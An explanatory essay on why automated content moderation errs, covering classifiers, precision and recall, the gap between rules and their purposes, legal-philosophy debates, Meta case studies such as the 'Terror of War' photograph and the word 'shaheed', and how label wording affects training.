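# Errors of automated content moderation and the gap between platform rules and their purposes

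## What automated moderation does and what counts as an error

Content moderation means finding posts, comments, images and accounts that break a website's rules and deciding what to do about them. Volunteers still do this by hand on some small forums, but large platforms do most of it with software. In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach use the term "algorithmic moderation" for systems that classify what users upload, by matching or by prediction, and lead to a decision such as removing a post, blocking it in one country or closing an account.

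Platforms use moderation software mainly because of the volume of content. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to *How technology detects violations* (2023) by Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta also says that for most kinds of violation, its software finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before any user reports it. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the software can find a post first and still misjudge it. The Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, describes some of these mistakes in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024).

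### From a purpose to a removal

A removal comes at the end of a chain that starts with somebody's idea of what the platform ought to prevent.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Concern about a harm, such as abuse | An intended norm: the ethical or social aim of the rule |
| Written rule | The intended norm | Policy text with definitions, lists and exceptions |
| Labelled examples | The policy text and a pile of past posts | The same posts, each with a human verdict |
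| Detection | A new post | A suspected type of violation |
| Score | The post and the suspicion | A number for how likely the post is to break the rule |
| Threshold | The number | A yes or no on whether to act |
| Action | The yes or no | Deletion, reduced visibility, human review, or nothing |
| Appeal | The user's objection | A confirmed or reversed decision |

In an invented example, a stranger sends a woman a private message calling people of her ethnic group cockroaches. She types the message out on her own page and writes above it: "A stranger sent me this today. I have reported him. Nobody should have to read this."

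The stated purpose of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy is to help people speak and connect more freely by preventing attacks on them for who they are. The written rule bans direct attacks on people over characteristics such as race, ethnicity or religion. Its list of banned attacks includes comparisons with insects, and mentions cockroaches by name. The policy allows people to repeat someone else's words to condemn or report on them if their intention is clear, so under the written rule the woman's post should stay up.

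A model learns from past posts that people have labelled using the policy. It picks up whatever patterns separate violating posts from the rest, but contains none of the policy's wording. If few of the acceptable examples quote insults, the pattern may be little more than the word "cockroaches" near the name of an ethnic group. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model makes the prediction, and a separate enforcement system deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. If the woman's post scores 0.93 out of 1 and the threshold for deletion is 0.90, the system deletes it before anyone has read the caption. If the threshold is 0.95, the system might send it to a review queue, which Meta orders by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

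Reviewers' decisions also help train the next version of the model, so a reviewer who hurries past the caption and confirms the violation adds another mislabeled example to the training data. If the woman appeals, she can supply information that the score left out. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta gave people appealing hate-speech removals a way to state what they had meant, and one in five of those who used it in February 2024 chose "to raise awareness". Nobody checked those statements individually, but they suggest that her situation is not unusual.

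### Matching, trained classifiers and language models

Matching looks for copies of images, videos and recordings already on a list. Software reduces each listed file to a hash, a short string of data that works as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hash of each new upload. Moderation systems generally use perceptual hashes, which record features a person would notice, such as the shapes in a picture or the frequencies in a song, so that a cropped or watermarked copy still matches. The cryptographic hashes that protect software downloads are little use here, because changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different string. Microsoft's PhotoDNA finds known images of child abuse by matching, and YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted music and video. A match is evidence that a file resembles one on the list, but it doesn't show whether the listed file belonged there or whether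 the uploader had a good reason to share it. The woman's typed message would probably pass, but a screenshot of it might not if a reviewer had already put the same image on the list.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples that scores how likely content is to break a rule, including content nobody has seen before. Earlier systems used lists of banned words, which could flag "association" because it contains "ass" and miss a deliberate misspelling. Simple classifiers treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while more complex ones represent each word by the words that usually appear around it. Many classifiers handled only a narrow task. Meta's *How AI is learning to see the bigger picture* describes one system for hate speech in English text, another for violence in photographs, and thousands more over the years, with further software to combine their outputs into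 a recommendation.

A language-model moderator is a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that receives the policy text along with a post and judges the post against it. It does not need new labelled examples for every rule. In principle, the policy text can state the exception for quoted abuse in words, so the model no longer has to infer it from labels. In 2024 the Oversight Board thought such tools might interpret meaning better and explain decisions to users, but it wanted proof that they could handle cultural and linguistic nuance, where earlier models had struggled.

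The families came into use in roughly that order, overlapping considerably and adding to older methods. In 1993 an automated filter was accidentally released on USENET, an early network of discussion boards. Facebook at first depended on users to report posts and staff to judge them, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). YouTube began experimenting with copyright matching in 2006. In 2016 Microsoft, YouTube, Google and Facebook announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist material, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. According to Meta's *The shift to generalized AI to better identify violating content* (2021), AI had become one of the company's most effective tools over the preceding five years. Researchers were testing language models on moderation tasks by 2024, and in March 2026 Meta's *Transforming content enforcement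 with AI* announced a phased move to AI-led enforcement.

### Counting mistakes

The usual way to judge these systems is to compare their decisions with a human verdict, called the reference label. A false positive is acceptable content that the system treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Precision is the share of removed items that really broke the rule, and recall is the share of all violating items that the system catches. A system can score well on one measure and very poorly on the other. For example, a system that deletes only the ten most flagrant posts on a platform may have perfect precision but miss nearly every violation. Deleting every post would give perfect recall but also remove all the acceptable posts. Precision also suffers when few posts break the rule.

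Quoted abuse is a well-documented source of false positives. Philosophers of language distinguish using an offensive expression from mentioning it, as when someone quotes or discusses it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested software on replies that oppose hateful or false claims. Across 1,826 pairs of claim and reply, the longest run of text shared by the two averaged 3.4 words, so the reply often repeated the phrase that a classifier had learned to penalise. Perspective, a widely used scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as toxic. GPT-4, prompted to classify the replies, labelled about 9% of them hateful.

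Those two figures have margins of error of several percentage points either way, and the models are now old, but the explanation has held up better than the figures. Over hateful and false claims together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had also failed to recognise a mention, against 4.5% of those in which it had recognised one. This is what one would expect if failing to recognise mentions caused the wrong flags, but it doesn't prove that, because some sentences may be hard both to recognise as mentions and to classify correctly.

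### Enforcement errors, rule errors and contested cases

A count of false positives takes for granted that somebody knows the right answer. It also lumps together mistakes that need quite different repairs.

An enforcement error is a decision that misapplies the written rule. Deleting the woman's post at a score of 0.93 is one, because Meta's exception covers the post. The Oversight Board describes a real case from Instagram, where a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian post showing symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allowed uncovered nipples for educational or medical purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" stood at the top of the image in Portuguese. The fault was in the detection rather than the rule. Meta improved its handling of text and other contextual signals, and over 30 days in early 2023 the changes helped send human reviewers 2,500 items that the old system would have removed.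 An enforcement error can also leave up a post that the rules prohibit. Meta's systems left up a Polish post that used coded language to urge transgender people towards suicide, though its policies already forbade this.

People make enforcement errors too, such as removing posts that report racist abuse. Automated systems have inherited this error and can now repeat it faster. Addady (2016), in *Facebook Apologizes for Blocking a Black Lives Matter Activist*, reported that Facebook had removed a screenshot of a racist email that the activist Shaun King had received, and had barred him from posting. The company restored his access after about six hours and called the removal a mistake; its standards already allowed users to share hate speech to raise awareness. A year later, the NZ Herald reported that a Boston mother's post quoting a racist insult to her sons had disappeared for most of a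 day. Facebook's notice to her blamed a member of its team.

A rule error is a decision that follows the written rule but defeats its intended norm. Suppose the woman posts the insult without a caption, trusting her friends to understand. Meta writes that "we may remove content" when a speaker's intention is unclear, so a reviewer can follow the rule and take the post down. The reviewer would then be removing the post of the person under attack, under a policy meant to let people speak without being attacked.

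The Oversight Board found a similar problem in a dispute over protests in Russia. Meta had removed a comment in which a supporter of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot", because "cowardly" counted as a negative claim about character. The Board accepted that the removal may have fitted a strict application of the bullying rule, but still judged it a disproportionate limit on expression. A more accurate classifier would only make the same removal more reliably. Fixing the problem requires changing the text of the rule or softening the consequences of breaking it. Meta chose the second option after the Board's decision and began to warn people before they publish something that may break a rule, so that they can edit it.

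A broad rule is not necessarily a rule error. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy generally allows people to share material in order to condemn bullying, but it bans videos of physical bullying against minors "shared in any context". The ban applies even to a parent who posts such a video to condemn it. It may still be right if its aim is to keep footage of the child from spreading, since the post exposes the child whatever the parent's motive. Whether a rule is in error depends on its purpose, which platforms do not always state.

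A contested case is a post on which informed people applying the same rule disagree. Suppose the woman's post had the one-word caption "Charming." One reviewer might read it as sarcasm and find the condemnation clear, while another might think the word could express amusement. The post could also be contested if it showed the sender's email address. The Portland Mercury's *Is Facebook Silencing Black Activists with Racist Bots?* reported that Facebook apologised for removing a woman's post of racist comments but warned her that some of the screenshots showed the commenters' email addresses. Some people would consider showing the addresses part of reporting abuse, while others would think it invites more abuse. More training data would only teach a classifier one side's answer. The platform needs either someone with the authority to decide and give reasons, or a more precise rule, which may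 produce rule errors of its own.

Inconsistent treatment alone does not make a case contested. In 2016 the civil rights lawyer Zahra Billoo's quotation from hate mail appeared on four Facebook accounts, with a note explaining its source, as the company's guidelines advised. Facebook removed two copies and left the other two up. Nothing in the NZ Herald's account suggests that informed reviewers had considered the same post and disagreed. Under the guidelines at the time, the two removals look like clear enforcement errors.

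Of the three, only an enforcement error is a failure to follow instructions, and it is the one the usual measures can detect best. If the reference labels come from reviewers who apply the written rule, removing the uncaptioned post counts as a correct decision and raises the system's precision. Whether the decision on the post captioned "Charming." counts as correct depends on which reviewer's verdict is used as the label. A platform could therefore report near-perfect precision while still removing posts by the people its rules were written to protect.

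## From purpose to written rule

Rule errors begin before any software is involved, when someone turns a purpose into a written rule for other people to apply. Legal philosophers have debated that step for more than sixty years, mostly using the hypothetical example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the *Harvard Law Review* published an exchange between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. People might argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, but an ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, and an official can turn it away without moral reasoning. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Fuller replied with the example of a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.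 The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but it endangers nobody, and Fuller thought the rule obviously did not cover it. He argued that even the ordinary car is an easy case only because everyone already has the rule's purpose in mind.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why a rule's wording can fail to match its purpose. In his account, a rule rests on a generalisation. Suppose a restaurant owner bans dogs after one runs around barking at the customers. She wants to prevent annoyance, and dogs often cause it. The ban is over-inclusive because it applies to a dog asleep in a handbag, and under-inclusive because it doesn't apply to a man shouting into his phone. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) points out that laws against drink-driving have the same two faults, since some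 people who have been drinking pose no special risk on the road and some sober people do.

The restaurant owner could close the gap by banning "anything that annoys other customers", but that would only restate the purpose and leave the waiter at the door to work out what will annoy people, which the rule was supposed to spare him. Schauer concluded that people follow a rule only if they give its wording some weight even when it doesn't serve the purpose. A waiter who admits every dog he judges harmless is applying the owner's purpose directly rather than following the rule on the sign.

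The "cowardly bot" removal came from an over-inclusive rule, but rules can also be under-inclusive, as an altered video of President Joe Biden showed. Someone had looped the moment when Biden's hand touched his adult granddaughter's chest as he placed a voting sticker there, so that he appeared to be groping her. The video stayed up because Meta's rule on manipulated media at the time covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they hadn't said. The Oversight Board advised companies to base such policies on the harm they want to prevent, in this case misleading viewers, instead of the technique used. Meta then announced plans to label a wider range of altered material. However, deciding whether a video is misleading takes far more judgement than deciding whether it was made with AI.

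### The price of a rule and the price of a standard

Lawyers call a provision like "no dogs" a rule and one like "nothing that annoys other customers" a standard. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, compared their costs in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He distinguished them by when someone works out what the law requires. The author of a rule does this in advance, while the people who apply a standard do it afterwards, case by case, and those subject to it have to guess what they will decide. Rules therefore cost more to write and less to apply, so which type is cheaper overall depends on how often the situation arises.

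When a detailed rule is faster to apply than a loose standard, a high volume of decisions quickly makes up for the extra time spent writing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detailed rule on nudity takes 500 hours to write and one minute to apply, while a loose standard takes 20 hours to write and six minutes to apply. The rule takes 480 more hours to write but saves five minutes on each decision, so it makes up the difference after 5,760 decisions. After a million decisions, the standard has taken about 100,000 hours of work and the rule about 17,000.

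That sum leaves out the cost of wrong decisions. Kaplow pointed out that over-inclusiveness comes from a provision being simple, and that a rule doesn't have to be simple. An author with enough time and foresight could write a long rule that gave the same results as a careful judge applying a standard. In practice the author runs out of both, and the situations she fails to provide for tend to be rare and unlike one another. Kaplow's analysis favours standards for those situations, because they arise too rarely to justify the cost of writing a detailed rule.

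### From one page to 26,298 words

Facebook began with something close to a standard. *The New Governors* (2018), by the law professor Kate Klonick, draws on her interviews with people who had built moderation teams at the large platforms. Facebook's early moderators worked from about a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, and otherwise took down what made them feel bad. Dave Willner, who helped write the later rules, told Klonick that the items on the list weren't wrong, but that no framework explained why they were there.

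A few colleagues who share an office and most of their assumptions can moderate by gut feeling. Klonick says platforms moved to detailed rules because they had more users and posts, an increasingly diverse public around the world, and larger teams of moderators whose own backgrounds differed. Two reviewers on different continents may feel quite differently about a photograph of a woman in a bikini, so if each follows their gut, whether it stays up depends on who reviews it. They are much more likely to agree on whether a nipple is visible, and they can decide that in seconds.

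Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar, describes similar pressures in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018). He also stresses that platforms write their guidelines for users, advertisers and lawmakers, to whom they have to justify what they remove. A reviewer's discomfort with a post is a weak justification. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) describes the resulting policies as instruments for enforcement more than theories of hate speech. They list protected groups and banned kinds of attack, then make exceptions for quotation, satire and replies that oppose hatred.

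Platforms' lists of rules have grown long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four platforms' policies and sorted them by function. Labels define what counts as a violation, the rationale gives the platform's reasons for the policy, and the details explain to enforcers how to apply it.

| Platform | Total words | Details | Rationale | Labels |
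|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Meta's policy is almost nine times as long as Bluesky's, and most of the difference is in the details, which make up 81% of Meta's text and 40% of Bluesky's. More than half of Bluesky's text gives reasons, compared with 12% of Meta's. The comparison is a little rough because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use. For their model experiments, Majumdar and colleagues had to substitute rules from Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. They argue that policies of this size put an unsustainable load on human moderators, although they did not measure that load. Meta's text takes well over an hour and a half to read at an ordinary speed.

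### Why exceptions don't close the gap

Many of the added words are exceptions. An exception usually fixes the case that prompted it, but like any general rule, it also covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should. Meta's allowance for nudity with an educational or medical purpose covers the Brazilian breast cancer post. But someone can also claim the allowance by labeling pornography an "anatomy lesson", while a photograph of a mother breastfeeding serves neither purpose and needs its own clause. If Meta narrows the allowance to exclude the pornography, it will again remove some health posts.

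Exceptions also interact. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how well AI models reason about moderation rules, is based on the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Two trained experts split each policy statement into its smallest separate rules and recorded how those rules affected one another. The work covered only nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, partly because the policies on these topics contain many contextual exceptions. Even ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 possible combinations, too many for a drafting team to consider each one.

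Some of the conditions that matter most don't appear in the post. *RuleSafe-VL* leaves out any rule that depends on a user's private history, because nobody can apply it from the picture and caption alone. Consent raises the same difficulty. A sexual image made with AI does harm because the person shown never agreed to it, but the image doesn't show whether she did. Meta used press reports as a sign of non-consent when it added a fake nude image resembling an American public figure to its list for automatic removal. A similar image resembling an Indian public figure had no such coverage, and Meta didn't add it until the Oversight Board asked. The Board pointed out that press coverage doesn't help private individuals. It proposed treating the use of AI in such images as a sign of non-consent, which would protect far more people but presumably also catch some images whose subjects had agreed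 to them.

Hart gave a more general reason in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The author of a rule can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so she hasn't decided what she wants in the cases she didn't foresee. When a child brings an electric toy car to the park, somebody has to weigh the quiet of the park against the child's pleasure for the first time. The sign doesn't settle this, because its author never decided it. Economists find the same limit in contracts, which can't provide for every event. Platforms meet new cases daily, some from users who have studied the exceptions to get around the rules.

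### "The Terror of War"

The best-known rule error in moderation concerns "The Terror of War", a photograph taken in Vietnam in June 1972 and long credited to Nick Ut of the Associated Press. It shows children running from a napalm attack, with nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc in the middle, naked and badly burned. The picture won a Pulitzer Prize. In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland included it in a Facebook post about photographs that had changed the history of warfare.

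Facebook's rule against child nudity existed to protect children from sexual exploitation and from people passing their pictures around. Its wording avoided questions about a photographer's or viewer's intent. In an email to *Aftenposten*, the Norwegian newspaper that took up Egeland's case, the company said it would remove any photograph of people showing fully nude genitals or buttocks, or a fully nude female breast. The photograph shows a naked child, so a reviewer who followed the wording would take it down. Facebook removed Egeland's post and suspended him, then removed the picture from *Aftenposten*'s page and Prime Minister Erna Solberg's.

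People had considered this exact picture beforehand. Two former employees told Reuters that October that Facebook had used it in training sessions as an example of what reviewers should remove, because it showed a naked child, in distress, who had not consented. If they were right, the reviewers applied the rule as its writers intended. People, not the algorithm that many commentators blamed, made the original decision, though software could repeat it on every copy.

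Facebook at first defended the removal by saying that it was hard to allow a photograph of a nude child in one instance and not in others. This argument is serious because a reviewer with a few seconds can see that a child is naked much more reliably than she can judge a picture's historical importance, and wrongly allowing an image could expose a child to lasting harm. On 9 September, after *Aftenposten*'s editor published a front-page letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company reversed its decision. It said that the value of sharing an iconic image outweighed the value of removing it, and that it would adjust its review systems to allow the picture.

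Letting one famous picture through is easy because matching software can recognise it, but the next war photograph won't be on any list when it first appears. In October 2016 Facebook went further and announced that it would allow more material that was newsworthy or important to the public even when it broke the rules. This restored a standard on top of the rules, one that takes a lot of work to apply. Meta has since allowed only specialist staff, not front-line reviewers, to grant the newsworthiness allowance, so a picture benefits only if somebody sends it up to them. Most users lack the influence that *Aftenposten* and a prime minister had to make that happen.

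Calling this a rule error requires a moral judgement, because, as Fuller thought, finding a rule's purpose always involves deciding what would be good for it to achieve. If the rule is meant only to stop the sexual exploitation of children, the removal did nothing to serve that purpose. But the former employees' reasoning makes sense if the rule is also meant to spare children the circulation of pictures they never agreed to, since the photograph is one of those. Kim Phuc has supported the picture's display as an adult, and her foundation's spokesperson criticised Facebook for fixing on the nudity. Her support answers the objection about consent for this picture, but other pictures show children who are still too young to be asked.

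### "Shaheed"

The photograph was a rare exception to a rule that mostly works, but Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" went wrong on ordinary uses of the word. Meta keeps a list of dangerous organisations and individuals, including terrorist groups and their members. At the time, it banned praise of anybody on the list to keep violent groups from using its platforms to recruit and to glorify their attacks. Thousands of reviewers had to apply the ban and "praise" is vague, so Meta made it more precise. One of its instructions was to count "shaheed" as praise whenever a post applied it to somebody on the list.

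English speakers usually translate "shaheed" as "martyr", and some people use it to celebrate killers. Arabic speakers also use it for people killed in accidents or by criminals, and speakers of other languages have borrowed it. Suppose a newspaper reports that a man on Meta's list has died in an air strike, and quotes his brother calling him "shaheed". Because the word refers to someone on the list, under the instruction the report counts as praise. Meta normally lets people report on, neutrally discuss or condemn those on its list, but it had excluded this word from those exceptions. Meta therefore removes the report, even though readers learn from it only that the man is dead and that his family mourns him.

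People made every choice that led to this result. They wrote the list, equated "shaheed" with praise and withheld the exceptions. Reviewers and automated systems then applied the instruction on an enormous scale. Software can easily search for a word and a list of names, but recognizing praise is much harder. Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals under its rules than any other single word or phrase. The company had doubts about its approach and asked the Board for advice.

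In its advisory opinion of March 2024, the Board found that the blanket treatment restricted expression disproportionately. It recommended that Meta stop presuming that the word was praise, and remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had listed. Posts with one of these signs would still be eligible for the exceptions if they reported on, discussed or condemned the person. Meta said in July 2024 that its early tests supported this approach and that it would adopt the three signs.

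The new version is still a rule, so it will still produce errors. A cousin's mourning post could be removed because the family's only portrait of the dead man shows him holding a rifle, while a post by someone who admires his killings could stay up if it contains only his name, his face and the word "shaheed". But such errors should be far less common than before, because a weapon in the picture is better evidence of support for violence than a word that people use for the dead in general. There are too many posts for specialist review to have achieved as much.

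### Do people follow the wording or the purpose?

Hart and Fuller each appealed to what any sensible person would say about the park, but Struchiner and colleagues asked people about a similar rule. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that had banned dogs to avoid bothering its customers, and each judged four of eight possible violations. Ninety per cent said that a quiet dog, easily mistaken for a toy, broke the rule. Only 27% said that a robot dog did, although the volunteers rated it as much more of a nuisance than the quiet dog. For a guide dog, the figure was 48%.

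The second study varied wording and purpose separately. Two hundred volunteers judged violations of four rules, about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. The examples below use the shoe rule, which a man makes to keep his floor clean, but the percentages are estimates across all four rules.

| Example | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose | Judged a violation |
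|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes | 93% |
| Brand-new shoes | Yes | No | 62% |
| Bare feet covered in mud | No | Yes | 22% |
| Clean bare feet | No | No | 4% |

Wording and purpose both mattered, but wording mattered more. The pattern was similar among the volunteers with legal training: 58% called cases like the new shoes a violation, while 25% said the same of cases like the muddy feet. The vehicles rule was an exception, probably because the test case was a toy car and most people didn't think it was a vehicle.

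Two further studies complicate this. In the third, 175 volunteers judged borderline cases, such as a driver who causes a crash while dictating a text message by voice under a law against texting at the wheel. One group judged whether he had broken the rule, another whether he had broken its wording, and another whether he was morally to blame. Across 24 cases, judgements that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with blame as with wording (0.61 and 0.55). The fourth study, with 364 people, returned to clear cases. When people were not asked about blame, they were about equally ready to call the two kinds of mismatch a violation, with scores on a seven-point scale of 3.46 for cases that broke only the wording and 3.54 for cases that defeated only the purpose. When they were also asked whether the person was to blame, the scores were 4.58 and 3.45. People seem to stick more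 closely to the wording when they can record their moral opinion separately.

Struchiner and colleagues recruited their samples from social media, and they concede that they didn't match the two kinds of violation for seriousness. A larger project led by Hannikainen, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), partly addresses the limits of those samples, with 5,794 participants in total and a survey experiment across 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the project's scenarios, in which a law meant to prevent accidents punishes drivers if a breathalyser detects any alcohol. One driver has used mouthwash, which violates only the wording, and another has taken ecstasy, which violates only the purpose. Participants again tended to follow the wording overall, and legal experts did so more than laypeople,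 though the strength of the tendency varied considerably between countries.

The project also tested a possible cause by having pairs of participants play a game that rewarded them for giving matching answers without communicating. They stuck more closely to the literal meaning when playing it, since both players could read the law but neither could be sure how the other felt about mouthwash. Content reviewers are in a similar position when their employer checks whether they agree with one another. The experiments didn't involve reviewers, but they suggest that the job would push people towards the wording even if many would give more weight to purpose on their own. Language models' judgements of rule violations also correlate very highly with people's in studies of this kind, according to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025).

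### The case for literal rules

Schauer defended applying rules literally, though he knew that this sometimes gives bad results. It is faster than finding the best answer to each case, and he thought it would often produce fewer mistakes overall. A reviewer who judges by a rule's purpose instead of its wording will correctly keep up some war photographs, but she will also misjudge purposes, believe false excuses and be lenient toward opinions she shares. A rule's errors should be compared with the errors that real reviewers would make without it, which could easily be worse.

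Literal rules also make moderation more predictable. If Facebook says that it removes visible nipples, rather than whatever is "inappropriate", users can tell whether they need to crop a picture before posting it. Predictability matters most where people disagree about morality, as they do on any global platform. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, whom Struchiner and colleagues quote, argue that even well-meaning people would need definite rules, because they would still disagree about what is right. Literal rules also treat people more equally, at least in the sense that a reviewer who dislikes a speaker's politics has less room to act on that dislike. And they make bias easier to prove. If a reviewer removes one party's nudity and leaves up the other's, anybody can compare the two decisions with the text.

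These benefits depend on wording that different people read the same way. *Standard Textualism*, a law review article, argues that reading laws by their ordinary meaning mostly produces standards, because ordinary language is loose. Much policy language is loose too. The word "nipple" is clear enough to settle most cases, but "praise" and "negative character claim" are not. A reviewer can be as biased in deciding what counts as praise as in deciding what is harmful. Platforms respond by replacing the loose word with a definite one, as Meta did with "shaheed". This makes decisions more predictable but causes rule errors.

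Rules also limit the bias of the people who apply them much better than the bias of the people who write them. People interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) overwhelmingly wanted moderation to be principled and consistent. Most of them called current practice inconsistent at best, largely because it is so hard to write one policy for the whole world. One said that people in the United States write most of the policies, which then apply everywhere. A reviewer in Amman who knew that a grieving brother meant no praise still had to remove his post. Every reviewer who applied the rule correctly made the same mistake, whereas one careless or prejudiced reviewer working without it would have misjudged only the posts in her own queue.

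## How classifiers learn a rule from labelled examples

A classifier learns a rule entirely from human verdicts on a large set of old posts, whereas a new reviewer can read the policy and ask a colleague what it means.

### What training does

The simplest text classifiers keep a number, called a weight, for every word. To score a post, the software adds up the weights of its words and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights start near zero, which puts every post at about 0.5. A training program then goes through the labelled posts and compares each score with the label. It slightly raises the weights of the words in a violating post that scored too low, and slightly lowers them for an acceptable post that scored too high. After many passes, the weights settle at values that make the scores match the labels about as closely as possible. A large neural network has millions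 of weights or more and can respond to word order or to shapes in a picture, but its training works on the same principle. Developers leave some labelled posts out of training and test the finished model on those.

This procedure doesn't favour the features that make a post wrong. In the case of the woman who quoted a stranger's insult, suppose that a training set contains 1,000 posts with the word "cockroaches" next to the name of an ethnic group. The writer is insulting people in 950 of them and reporting an insult in the other 50. A model that relies on the word alone will match 95% of the labels. To get the last 5% right, it would have to learn to recognise reporting, which takes many forms, from "I have reported him" to a single emoji with rolling eyes. Fifty examples aren't many to learn that from. The rule is aimed at attacks, and the word is only a sign of one, but it is a good enough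 sign for the model to do very well in testing.

The way people collect training data can make this worse. As Gligorić and colleagues point out, researchers typically build datasets of harmful content by searching for keywords that tend to accompany harm, then asking labellers something like whether the text contains hateful or disrespectful language. A quoted insult does contain hateful language, so a labeller who answers that question as worded will mark the woman's post as hateful, and the model will learn from a wrong label.

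### Asking about facts and asking about violations

The wording of the question affects the labels people give, even when the rule is simple and no quotation is involved. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed this with four invented rules. Each rule listed three observable features, and anything with at least one of them broke the rule.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when people labelled only the features |
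|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative comments about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

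For each setting they gathered 2,000 photographs or comments from existing collections. Across all settings, they recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Twenty people labelled each item in each version of the task, and nobody did more than one version for the same setting.

In the factual version, each participant looked at a photograph, for example of a dog, and said whether the dog was large, whether it was badly groomed and whether it was aggressive. Participants never saw the pet code. The researchers applied it afterwards, counting a violation if the participant had said yes to any of the three. In the judgement version, other participants read the code, said whether the dog broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

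The factual version produced more violations in every setting, as the last column of the table shows, although logically the two versions should give the same result. People were less likely to report 11 of the 12 features when they were also deciding whether something broke a rule. The two versions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labellers had disagreed with the rest, this rose to 63%.

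A further group, told the setting but not the rule, also labelled the features differently from the judges, who had read the rule. The comparison tested whether the judges' answers differed because they knew more about the setting. "High skin exposure" might mean one thing at an office and another at a party, so the group was told, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. For meals and dogs, the extra context made no significant difference. The gap also remained when the judges were asked for the features before the verdict instead of after it, and when they were asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it.

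Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly calling a medium-sized dog large is a small mistake, but if you wrongly say that the dog breaks the building's code, its owner may have to give it up. People who feel that difference will not report a violation in close cases. This explanation fits the results well, but it remains an interpretation because the experiment did not measure people's motives.

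A rule with several features can also magnify a small difference between labellers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factual labeller has a 20% chance of saying yes to each of three borderline features, and that her three answers are independent. Her chance of saying yes at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If someone judging the violation has a 15% chance for each feature, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, so a five-point gap on each feature produces a gap of about ten points on the verdict.

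The team then trained models on each kind of label and tested both on new items, using the judgement labels as the correct answers. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations in all four settings. They were harsher than human judges because training pulls a model's scores towards the labels, and borderline dogs had more "violation" labels in the factual data than people would have given them as judges. Nothing in the factual data showed that the labellers would have been more lenient if asked about the rule.

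On average, switching to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding between half and 95% of the data. For the forum comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on judgement labels improved it by 5.5%. But the results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and some of the differences there weren't statistically significant.

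Comments are the setting closest to content moderation, and the gap there was among the smallest. The researchers had also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were more common than they would be on a real platform. The lenient answer may not always be the right one. A platform looking for sexual images of children may well want doubtful cases to count as violations. But it should decide that deliberately, and a company that buys or reuses labels may not know which question the labellers answered. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that factual labels are standard practice, and name the toxicity tool Perspective as one example, but they concede that companies disclose too little to prove it. They recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset or a model disclose the exact question its labellers were asked.

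### The breast cancer post

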